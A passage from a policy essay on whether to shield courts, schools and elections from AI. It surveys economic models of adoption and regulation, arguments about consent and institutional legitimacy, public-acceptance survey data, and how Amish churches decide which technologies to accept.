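Acemoglu and Lensman also give the most direct economic argument for shielding particular domains. Firms in their model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in every one. A single tax on all sectors is easier to run and delays adoption everywhere, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, because the firms that expect to bear the least damage still go first.

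That order may be badly wrong. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A government can then do better with a moratorium confined to some domains, which bans the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could harm society most and leaves the others free to choose. If those sectors are exactly the ones where firms risk the least themselves, such a ban does at least as well as any uniform tax. Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining a tax with a ban generally works better than either alone.

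A government still has to know which sectors are dangerous. It needs less precision than it would to set a separate tax for each sector, but if it chooses wrongly, it keeps useful technology out of a safe sector and allows it into a risky one.

### When harm shows up only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much the optimal adoption rate depends on it. In his own model, society learns of harm only through use, so if AI is harmful and a tenth of its potential users adopt it, society has a one-in-ten chance of finding out before the next decision.

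Gans compares how much society should adopt AI at first if society can learn more about the risks with how much it should adopt if it cannot. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt more at first | An optimist should adopt less, a pessimist may adopt more |
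| In the laboratory | No change | An optimist should adopt less, a pessimist should not change |

With the payoffs in the worked example, a government that can never learn whether the reform is bad should adopt it only if the chance that it is bad is below 25%. If a year of full use would reveal the truth and the government could then withdraw, it should adopt the reform even if that chance is as high as 77%. Within that limit, a government that thinks the reform is probably bad should still try it in order to find out.

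Gans suggests that laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials. They work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test might show that a chatbot makes assessment harder and could discourage pupils, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone has it. Most of the domains that people want to shield involve such changes in behaviour, which weakens the case for simply waiting.

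But a local shield doesn't stop use everywhere. A city that keeps AI out of its schools can learn from what happens in cities that let it in. Gans points out that places tend to produce too little of this knowledge, since their neighbours can use it without producing any themselves. If every school system waited for another to go first, they would have little evidence to examine during the year of study.

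Some knowledge is also hard to gain from other people's experience. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. If the company waits, the technology improves but the company gains no skill in using it. The model comes from a venture investor and concerns businesses, so it is weak evidence about courts. Still, judges and teachers presumably also learn some things only from practice.

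### Limited trials

If people learn about an AI system's risks by using it, but full adoption is risky, a trial is the obvious compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study when to require one. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited group. The developer bears little of the harm to others and expects less harm than the regulator does.

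Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few testers teach the most, so the chance of learning something useful rises steeply while a trial is small and levels off as it grows. In Gans's model, the chance rises in a straight line. In the worked example, if the chance of exposing a bad reform rises with the square root of the pilot's size, a pilot at 5% of full scale has a 22% chance of doing so and is worth about 30, compared with 20.8 under Gans's assumption. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that some trial is worthwhile whenever the risk looks too high for full release, unless the fixed costs of running it are too great.

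In their model, taxes do not produce the right amount of testing. A developer who thinks harm is unlikely will not worry enough about having to pay for it later. The regulator could charge for expected harm in advance, but the correct charge depends on what the developer privately believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. The regulator does better by capping the number of users in the trial and then, depending on the results, approving wide release or ordering withdrawal.

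By contrast, Gans's paper on the direction of innovation finds that making firms liable for harm afterward usually works better than restricting them in advance. Gans assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk, and Guerreiro and colleagues agree that charging firms for actual harm works in that case. So the choice between a liability rule and a compulsory trial depends partly on whether developers share the regulator's estimate of the risk. It also depends on whether developers could pay for the damage from a large disaster, and many could not.

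Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversible release by giving the later period no weight, so trials have no role and the regulator either approves or forbids the product at the start. That treatment is too strict where a permanent mistake can be kept small. In the worked example, a pilot that reveals the truth is still worth 69.4 even if its users are stuck with a bad reform for all ten years.

Their paper mentions one recent case. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that it could learn about the risks before a wider release. This shows that a developer will sometimes run a limited trial voluntarily, but the developer still chooses the size of the trial and decides what counts as passing.

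### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. In each period the firm chooses how much to expand use, if at all, and it cannot later scale back. The technology is either good, in which case society gains more as its use grows, or bad, in which case society loses more. The two ways of learning can interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years.

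The regulator may know less than the firm. The firm also wants to expand more than society would like, because it escapes some of the harm from a bad technology or takes an outsized share of the gains from a good one. The regulator can respond with taxes, caps or both.

An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up the technology. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were in charge and knew only what it knows now. The firm pays nothing for staying below the cap. The regulator raises the cap when reassuring evidence arrives and leaves it where it is when the evidence is worrying.

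Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no rule gives the regulator a better guarantee than the cap. Under the cap, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is to expand. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't. If the firm does know more, the cap lets it act on that knowledge only by going slower. A firm keener than society to expand will hold back only when it has a strong reason, such as bad news or the prospect of learning something important soon, so society gains from its restraint.

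The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the outset, for instance by combining the cap with payments that vary below it. But the regulator could later improve on those rules, and a firm that expected this might adjust its behaviour to influence the new rule. Among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has reason to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This is useful for a government that cannot bind its successors.

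A regulator needs less information to set a cap than a tax, because it can set the cap from its own knowledge, without guessing what the firm believes or how much of the harm will fall on others. But the guarantee concerns the worst case, so a regulator that understood the firm well might do better with some other rule.

The argument also fails if the people adopting the technology are more cautious than society would want. A company selling software to schools is probably less cautious than that, as the model assumes. But a court that fears blame for every error may adopt a useful tool too slowly, and a cap would not speed it up. New York's cap on school pilots will work as an adaptive speed limit only if the city adjusts the cap as it learns from the pilots.

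Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow growth also gives people time to make a technology safer, for example through new laws or technical research. In their model, a bad technology can become a good one over time, but this happens more slowly if the technology is already widely used. With this change, the speed limit is still the best rule, and waiting becomes more valuable. This resembles the argument about adjustment costs, except that people use the time to reduce the danger as well as to cope with it.

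They do not claim that governments should impose a limit now. In June 2026, they judged that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave it to democratic debate to decide where any limits should lie, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### What the models leave out

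In all these models, policy is judged by what a planner who wants the best for society would choose. Real regulators have their own interests. An official may keep a ban in place because nobody gets blamed for a benefit that never arrived, or lift one because a company has lobbied well. Judges who decide whether AI may do judicial work have a stake in the answer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem shows that a regulator acting for society's sake would not be tempted to change course, but it doesn't cover one who changes course for his own benefit. Gans also sets aside the fear that AI will concentrate economic and political power, which he doubts any amount of testing could resolve.

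Another assumption in the models is that people will recognise harm when it occurs, through a disaster or a bad trial result. A slow decline in pupils' ability to write might go unnoticed for years, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model those years would count as evidence of safety. Meanwhile, people may come to depend on AI in that domain, making it harder to remove. A government that plans to reverse course later could therefore misjudge both how much it has learned and how easily it can act.

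Adding up gains and losses hides who gets which. A pilot that harms 5% of pupils for a year may greatly benefit everyone who comes after them, but those pupils do not get the year back. The calculation assumes that other people's gains can make up for their loss, and their parents may reject that assumption.

The models also leave out disagreement about values. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers and regulators can disagree about how likely harm is, and a good trial can bring their estimates closer together. But two parents might both accept that software marks essays as accurately as a teacher does and still disagree about whether a machine should judge their child's work, and more evidence will not settle that disagreement. Genus and Stirling make a related criticism, that innovation policy puts more effort into deciding how to introduce a technology already on its way than into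 deciding which technologies to pursue. They want the people who choose which technologies to pursue to be accountable to the public for that choice.

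## Consent, understanding and the choice of domains

A parent's objection to having a machine judge a child's work belongs to a wider argument about institutions whose decisions bind people:

1. Some institutions work only if the people subject to them can understand how they reach decisions, and will accept those decisions even when they lose.
2. AI can change how such an institution reaches decisions in ways that those people do not understand or have not accepted.
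3. Better results do not by themselves bring understanding or acceptance.
4. An improvement in results does not justify removing something that an institution needs in order to work.

It follows that better results alone do not justify bringing AI into these institutions.

### How well the premises hold

Courts and elections clearly depend on public acceptance. Drivers can use a bridge without knowing anything about engineering, but an election settles who governs only if the losers accept the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their respect for the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether the outcome favored them.

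The standard of understanding has to be modest, though, because few defendants know the rules of evidence and few voters could describe how officials count their ballots. Germany's Constitutional Court has nonetheless held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. Most people rely on being able to demand reasons and have someone they trust examine those reasons.

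Whether AI takes this away depends on how it is used. Software can transcribe a hearing without changing the judge's reasoning, but software that sets the sentence replaces it. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind either, but a judge must give reasons that a higher court can reject, and must answer for them. If an AI system gave reasons that a court could test in the same way, and an official answered for the result, the second premise would be much weaker for that system.

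The third premise is strongest where people cannot agree on what a better result is. Officials can check a machine's count of ballots against a careful hand count, but they have no comparable way to check a prison sentence. Researchers can measure reoffending, or whether similar offenders receive similar terms. But punishment is also supposed to reflect what offenders deserve and leave room for mercy, and people weigh these aims differently. Calling an AI system's sentences better therefore requires choosing a standard. Even so, people may come to accept such a system after living with good results.

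The fourth premise is the weakest. If an AI system could halve the number of wrongful convictions, delaying its use until the public felt comfortable would leave innocent people in prison to protect other people's confidence in the courts. Loss of understanding is a strong reason against a change, but a large enough gain can outweigh it.

### Walzer's spheres

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer explains why a result that counts as good in one domain may not in another. He argues that a society gives goods such as medical care, public office, education and political power their own meanings, and that each good's meaning determines how to distribute it fairly. Medical care should go to the sick, and votes should go equally to all citizens. Injustice arises when people use success in one domain to gain control of the rest, as when a rich man buys a verdict.

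One of Walzer's examples is Pullman, Illinois, which the railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built for his workers in the 1880s. The houses were good by the standards of the day. Pullman owned the whole town and governed it as he ran his factory, but Walzer held that owning the town gave him no right to rule its residents.

By the same reasoning, selling a fast and cheap AI system may make a company successful by the standards of the market, but that success does not entitle it to decide how judges reason or what pupils learn. Walzer's theory also gives a reason to worry about one company supplying several domains, even if it serves each well.

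The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Walzer's book in 1983, objected that people often disagree about what a good means, in which case no shared meaning can settle the matter. Walzer had written that a just society then provides proper channels for the disagreement and allows for alternative arrangements. This is sensible advice for a school system whose parents are divided over AI marking, but it leaves open what the system should decide.

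### Institutions that correct mistakes

Courts, elections and schools also have a special claim to protection. People use courts to challenge wrongs and elections to remove bad rulers, and schools teach them to judge when either is needed. If AI disrupts warehouse scheduling, customers will complain and voters can demand a law. But damage to courts or elections takes away some of people's power to notice and reverse mistakes everywhere else, including mistakes about AI.

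A factory or hospital may give up a harmful AI system only because a court orders it to or a new government changes the rules. Damage to courts or government would therefore make AI harder to reverse in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model of adoption leaves this out, because they assume that a sector's chance of getting stuck does not depend on what happens in other sectors.

The argument may be too broad. Newspapers, universities and statistical agencies also help people discover mistakes, and shielding all of them would mean shielding much of public life. Schools fit the argument less well than courts do, because their effect on a society's judgement takes many years to appear.

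The ability to find and reverse mistakes needs protecting, and keeping AI out entirely will sometimes weaken it. A court with a long backlog corrects few mistakes, and AI could help reduce the backlog. Judges who have never used AI may also be bad at evaluating evidence that AI has produced.

### Three ways AI may wear institutions down

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) make the much stronger claim that AI, used as its makers intend, will degrade the law, universities, journalism and democratic life, and will probably destroy them. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine. Courts and hospitals are the organisations that put those norms into practice.

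They argue that AI undermines expertise whether it is right or wrong. When it seems good enough, managers replace people with it. The remaining staff get less practice, and employees no longer pass their knowledge on to their successors. When it is wrong, staff must find and fix its mistakes, or the mistakes spread.

AI also removes deliberation from decisions. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient learns the cost but probably not the reason. The software applies a rule that somebody chose, but staff can no longer see the rule, argue about it or make an exception. Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions need people who will disobey. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error.

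The remaining effect is weaker ties between people. Someone who spends more time with a flattering chatbot gets less practice at handling disagreement, a skill colleagues and citizens need to solve problems together. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. In the survey, 42% of workers who had received it came to see the colleague responsible as less trustworthy.

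These effects could combine in court. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who imposes a sentence well above the prosecutor's recommendation and explains only that an AI system has reliably balanced the aims of punishment. The defendant cannot contest the reasoning or know whether the next defendant will get the same treatment. Hartzog and Silbey also think statistics cannot settle whether someone "takes responsibility" for a crime, because that requires human judgement and a narrative.

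These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not show that institutions will collapse. Hartzog and Silbey do not measure how large the effects are or compare similar institutions with and without AI. Their evidence on lost skills includes a survey of knowledge workers who reported on their own thinking. They reject safeguards largely because people under pressure take shortcuts, but a judge with a light caseload faces less pressure than a call-centre worker.

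Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, asks what the paper he is replying to compares AI with. In the abstract of his reply, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says the paper describes institutions as they ought to function. Real courts are often slow, and many people go to them without a lawyer. For someone who cannot afford one, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help at all. Perlman's school has embraced AI and he drafted the reply with an AI model, but his question still needs an answer.

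Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, suggests that they disagree about method. Perlman wants an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each use. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as treating the threat as so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Horwitz also doubts that AI is the original cause of institutional decline. He argues that respect for institutional roles was already collapsing in 2020, when the publisher of *The New York Times* gave in to a staff revolt against the opinion editor. If he is right, shielding institutions from AI would slow their decline but not stop it.

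In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the paper but wants the word "generative" in its title, because he thinks its criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. His view would favour a moratorium with a condition for ending it over a permanent ban.

Hartzog and Silbey propose few specific shields. They call for clear bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, and dismiss individual consent as inadequate. One person who clicks "agree" cannot accept a change on behalf of everyone else who relies on the institution, so the argument from consent requires a collective decision.

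### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of all of society without any sudden advance in AI or any plot by AI systems. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, the government has less reason to consider what they want.

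Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which draw income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The law might also become too complex for citizens to use without AI. People would then be giving something close to nominal approval to the laws of a whole country.

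Kulveit and colleagues argue that the checks by which the state restrains companies and culture restrains the state can fail together. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, those people depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

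Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's autonomy in particular domains and limit its ownership of assets. Governments could also tax revenue from AI and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The researchers expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. Each one means giving up something valuable, so people have a reason to evade it, and countries that refuse the limits may become the most powerful.

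The comparison with oil states may not hold. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich from oil, so a government can have a large independent income and still answer to voters. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, which is a reason to protect them early. AI might also increase citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, although citizens would need a way to know that the delegates were faithful.

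Competition also puts less pressure on some domains than on others. A county that keeps human judges does not lose its defendants to a faster county, so a limit on AI in courts may last longer than one on AI in manufacturing. But shielding the courts would not restore people's economic importance. A country could employ only human judges and teachers while living off taxes on AI companies, so this argument supports economy-wide measures at least as much as shields.

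### What people find acceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 American adults, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person rated 12 uses of AI from a list of 100, so about 70 people judged each use. They rated them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral, and also ticked which of five qualities each use had.

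| Use | Acceptability | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding whom the user should vote for | 2.11 | 67% | 63% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Deciding university admissions | 2.90 | 55% | 63% |
| Managing elections, including registration and counting | 2.99 | 81% | 66% |
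| Grading student work without human review | 3.23 | 52% | 67% |
| Giving lectures in place of a teacher, as a robot | 3.72 | 37% | 48% |
| Designing school curricula | 4.26 | 46% | 58% |

The five qualities were risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Together they predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. For uses by organisations, leaving aside questions about how to treat AI itself, Eriksson and colleagues' estimates give

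acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

where each term is the share of raters who ticked that quality. For election management, the shares were 0.81, 0.43, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.66. The formula gives 2.99, the same as the actual rating. If every rater had seen a benefit, it would give about 3.6, still on the unacceptable side of neutral. Benefit was not even a statistically significant predictor for these uses. This fits the premise that better results do not by themselves bring acceptance, although the study did not show anyone evidence of better results.

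People who already disliked a use may have ticked more bad qualities. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. With this weighting, the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variation. The averages don't show how much people disagreed, since differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings.

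The survey does not show that the public agrees with the argument about correcting mistakes. Flying passenger planes without a pilot on board scored 1.94 and using a robot to care for children scored 1.89, both close to the score for criminal sentencing. Many of the lowest-rated uses also had AI acting without human review. People who reject these uses might accept a tool that advises a judge or teacher, so the ratings support reserving decisions for humans more than they support banning AI completely.

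Acceptance may also change with experience. People with more experience of a particular use of AI generally found it more acceptable, with a median correlation of 0.21 for organisational uses. Experience may reassure people, or people who already like a use may be more likely to encounter it. If experience does reassure people, shielding a domain from AI could preserve the opposition that defenders of the shield cite to justify it.

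### Objections to asking for consent

Nobody alive consented to the existing courts or voting rules either. David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that living under a government does not amount to consenting to it, just as a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not agree to obey its captain by staying when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Requiring consent only for new arrangements seems biased towards existing ones.

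Defenders can reply that people need a working way to contest an institution more than a record of agreeing to it. Citizens can appeal against a judgment or vote for a party that promises to change the courts. This reply justifies existing practice only where those routes work. Most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, with no trial to test the evidence, so a defender of the present system cannot simply contrast AI with a careful judge and jury.

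Groups may disagree about whether to shield a domain from AI. Teachers might want AI marking because it saves them hours, taxpayers might want it because it saves money, and parents might oppose it. A national survey mostly records the views of people who are not currently in court or at school. People subject to a decision have a stronger claim to be heard, but pupils cannot vote, and few people would want defendants alone to design the criminal courts.

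How people can consent to AI depends largely on whether the domain can offer alternatives. A school system could run some classes with AI marking and some without, and let families choose. An election needs one set of counting rules for everyone, so a majority has to settle them, subject to any constitutional protections for minorities. An Amish community that decides together which devices to allow has an easier task because its members already share many of the standards they judge by.

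Requiring everyone's consent to a change also gives the most reluctant group a veto, and judges or teachers who run the consultation may be protecting their own jobs. An authority can reduce these risks by asking the people the institution serves and setting a deadline for their answer. At the deadline, defenders of the shield should have to justify renewing it. Otherwise, a temporary shield can become permanent without anyone having to argue that it should.

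### Tests for choosing a domain

These arguments suggest six tests for whether to shield a domain from a particular use of AI. The last column applies them to an AI judge that issues binding orders in small claims, such as a tenant's claim for a deposit.

| Test | Question | AI judge for small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Would failure make other mistakes harder to find or reverse? | Only slightly, if a human judge can hear appeals |
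| Procedure | Do people have good reason to care who decides, even if the result is the same? | Yes, because the order binds the loser |
| Reversal | Would the old way of working be hard to restore? | Not if the court keeps enough human judges |
| Exit | Would people be unable to refuse the AI without serious loss? | Yes, if the court imposes it on both sides |
| Acceptance | Do the people affected reject the use after a chance to learn about it? | Unknown; the general public rated it 2.64 |
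| Alternative | Would people still get an adequate service without AI? | Often not, since some would abandon the claim |

In each row, a "yes" favours a shield, and here the answers conflict. Counting the answers would not help, because the tests protect different people. The tenant who would otherwise give up the claim gains from a cheap and quick decision, while the landlord may never have agreed to let a machine decide. If AI managed a national election, the correction test would deserve the most weight, because voters might have no other peaceful way to remove a government that had gained from an error. A mistake about one deposit is much less serious if someone can appeal.

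A court could begin with cases where both sides choose an AI judge, and let either side appeal to a human for free. That would meet the landlord's objection and produce some evidence about how the system performs. But a landlord who hopes the tenant will give up has good reason to refuse. To help that tenant, the court would have to impose the AI judge on the landlord, which is hard to defend unless a human hears the case afresh on appeal.

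## How the Amish decide which technologies to accept

Amish churches have decided together which technologies to allow for more than a century. Their practice is a working example of the collective consent sought by people who want to shield parts of society from rapid AI change. The Amish are pacifist Christians descended from radical Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. More than 300,000 of them lived in the United States and Canada in 2015, according to the historian Nolt in *You hold the whole world in your hand*.

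Elizabethtown College's *Technology* explains that the Amish use modern technology selectively, although many outsiders think they reject it. Most groups refuse television and power from the public grid but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and camping equipment. The writer Kevin Kelly, who describes his visits to Amish farms in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, even found enthusiasm for genetically modified maize. An insect topples ordinary stalks, which farmers then have to pitch into the thresher by hand. The modified plants stay upright, so a family can keep its old machinery instead of buying an expensive modern harvester.

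### From trial to rule

A decision usually begins when someone starts using a new technology. Jameson Wetmore, a social researcher who trained as an engineer, gave Quartz the example of a man who tires of his axe and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but no rule forbids it yet. In Kelly's version, the early adopter first asks his bishop, who agrees on condition that the man will give the technology up if the church decides it is doing harm.

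Neighbours, relatives and ministers then watch what happens, sometimes for years. They also watch the non-Amish, who have usually had the technology for much longer.

The matter then goes to the church district, a congregation of about sixteen to twenty households. Twice a year, before communion, members review the Ordnung, the district's mostly unwritten rules. Nolt says that each baptised man and woman has an equal vote. Much of the persuasion happens beforehand in private conversations, and members pay attention to what neighbouring districts allow.

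The district may accept the technology, refuse it or accept it with conditions. Kelly reports that church leaders ruled against credit cards after a trial, because some farmers fell into debt and their relatives had to help them. When two ministers who worked as building contractors asked to try mobile phones, the bishops suggested that the ministers keep the phones in their drivers' vans. Members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung, and according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the church may discipline or even excommunicate those who break that promise.

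Nolt says that a bishop cannot decide for the church but does manage the agenda. A bishop can delay a vote on something new or ignore a practice that is gradually spreading. Kelly writes as if the bishops decide, but Nolt has studied the Amish for much longer.

Nolt also says that the burden of proof is always on change, but this applies mainly when the church reviews its rules. Where no tradition exists, members have plenty of room to experiment, and can start using a chainsaw, for example, without permission. The Amish method is therefore closer to New York's capped pilots in high schools than to its moratorium for younger pupils.

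### What the church asks

The Amish mainly ask how a technology will affect family, community and faith. Nolt says they worry most about tools that make people self-reliant, because a person who doesn't need others drifts away from the church. They care less about efficiency, although their businesses have to survive.

This concern leads the Amish to protect some parts of life more strictly than others. Schools have the strictest rules, and most have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Homes come next, because parents raise children and the church worships there. Rules are looser in barns and workshops, and contractors who build houses for outsiders may use the widest range of equipment.

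Some rules serve the separate purpose of keeping the Amish visibly different from their neighbours, according to a 2007 article by Wetmore that the website Peaceful Societies summarises.

These explanations may make the process look more rational than it is. *The Functionalist Problem in Kraybill's Riddle of Amish Culture* (Billig and Zook, 2017) criticises scholars, chiefly Donald Kraybill, the best-known writer on the Amish, for finding a useful purpose behind everything the Amish do. A scholar who commented on Pauling and Phillips's *Steel-Manning the Amish* adds that a decision can feel like "a roll of the dice", depending on who speaks when and who gets talked down. The reasons people now give for the rules on cars and telephones may therefore be tidier than the original debates.

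### Why the Amish hire cars but do not own them

When cars first appeared, Kelly says, the Amish noticed that drivers went shopping or sightseeing in other towns instead of visiting family, friends and the sick. A car also let its owner show off, whereas buggies look much alike and all travel at about ten or twelve miles an hour. A trip to the shop by buggy can take half a day, so someone who runs out of eggs asks a neighbour.

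Most Amish churches therefore forbid members to own or drive cars but let them pay a non-Amish driver. The passenger has to find a driver, agree on a time and pay for the trip, so people rarely go to town on a whim. Many men share hired vans to the factories where they work. Nolt explains that giving up ownership means giving up control and becoming indebted to someone else. The church objects to the independence that comes from always having a car available, and hiring one largely avoids that, though the arrangement can look hypocritical to outsiders.

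The same reasoning applies to computers. For *Amish Workarounds* (2014), the communication scholar Lindsay Ems interviewed five church leaders in northern Indiana who owned businesses. They relied on trusted non-Amish people to build websites, do online banking and place advertisements. One leader, whom she calls Amos, said this made it harder for him to use technology in ways he shouldn't.

Not everyone accepted the rule on cars. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*, a church in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, divided in 1927, and the new group, the Beachy Amish, soon adopted cars and electricity. The group kept the Amish name, but Wetmore says that a community that accepts cars or television is no longer Amish, which shows how far the rule has come to define who belongs.

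### How the telephone left the house

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines led to a series of conflicts, and in 1910 the households collectively disconnected their phones. The church also thought telephone conversations lost too much, because callers could not see each other's expressions or share a silence.

A telephone was still useful sometimes, so families put up booths at the ends of farm lanes and shared them. The walk discouraged idle chat, and calls didn't interrupt supper. Over time, business owners moved their phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a "best time to call" of 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when they stand beside an outdoor phone.

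Mobile phones upset this arrangement. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites that had no landlines. Nolt thinks most churches would gradually have accepted a device that only made calls. But phones gained texting, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access, which the Amish already associated with television and pornography. An Amish businessman who spoke to young people in Lancaster in 2014 said that individuals cannot consistently make good choices alone, and that a private screen hides their choices from anyone who could help.

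Some churches responded by separating the telephone from the internet again. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had replaced their mobile phones with a box that carries calls over the wireless network to a cordless handset but cannot send texts or use data.

In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a cruder device from a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work each day. It was a landline phone in a plywood box, powered by a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Each crew shared one, everyone nearby could hear the call, and it was too bulky to carry. Ministers hoped it would make personal mobile phones unnecessary.

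### Limits that people can see

Some Amish groups allow tractors only if they have steel wheels. Such a tractor can work on the farm, but the owner cannot use it on the road as a substitute for a car. If the church instead told farmers to keep their tractors off the road, someone would have to watch where they drove, whereas any neighbour can see whether a tractor has steel wheels.

A shared phone hut works in much the same way. Anyone can see whether a telephone wire runs to a house, but somebody would have to listen to the calls to enforce a rule against gossip. Amish workshops run many of their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, partly because compressed air has so few other uses; one minister told Wetmore that nobody has yet worked out how to run a television on it.

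Such limits fail when a device is small or has many uses. An inverter, which turns battery or generator power into ordinary household current, can run a television as well as an adding machine. A phone fits in a pocket, and Wetmore observes in CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* that rules are hard to follow "when you can't be caught breaking them". In one northern Indiana home, Ems saw a phone charger attached to a car battery beside a couple's bed.

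Ems often met people who owned mobile phones that their churches forbade. She thinks they were adapting the rules responsibly, in conversation with their families and churches, rather than exploiting loopholes. In *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of her book for Anabaptist World, David Weaver-Zercher compares her view to saying that his son respects his values because the son breaks the rules only when he isn't looking. He adds that ministers preach against the devices but often do little to stop business owners from using them.

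The Mennonite businessman Allen Hoover has tried to limit what computers can do, much as steel wheels limit tractors. Mennonites are close religious relatives of the Amish, and his Old Order congregation has similar rules. Since 2004 he has sold word-processing machines with no internet, games or music. Every unit is identical and users cannot add programs, so a church that knows the model knows what each machine can do. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he sells about 400 a year (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026). Some communities banned the machines because they were too close to ordinary computers. More often, communities wanted extra programs, built their own machines and eventually began using the internet.

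### Amish businesses and AI chatbots

*Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, Erik German's May 2026 article in New York Magazine, reports on Amish people in Holmes County, Ohio, who use AI. It centres on the Wengerd family. Daniel Wengerd is a business owner and a minister in an Old Order church that bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. The rules German lists restrict devices and connections, and none singles out AI.

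Daniel's cousin Ian owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff and does some work for state and federal agencies. He started testing a chatbot soon after it came out. Harrison Dupré writes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that the main uses German found were emails, contracts, spreadsheets and general business management. Ian said he would have to close the business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

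The people German interviewed use the internet almost entirely at work, through Christian filtering services. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens and manages property, said he could not ask a chatbot questions in bed because he had no access to one there. Some use is still personal. Daniel, for example, used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

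Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how John's brother Lewis needed information about an excavating machine when he had no computer nearby, so he called ChatGPT's phone number from his flip phone. His church allows flip phones because they keep users away from most of what a smartphone offers. But ChatGPT runs on a distant computer and people can reach it with just a voice call, so limiting the device does little to limit the service.

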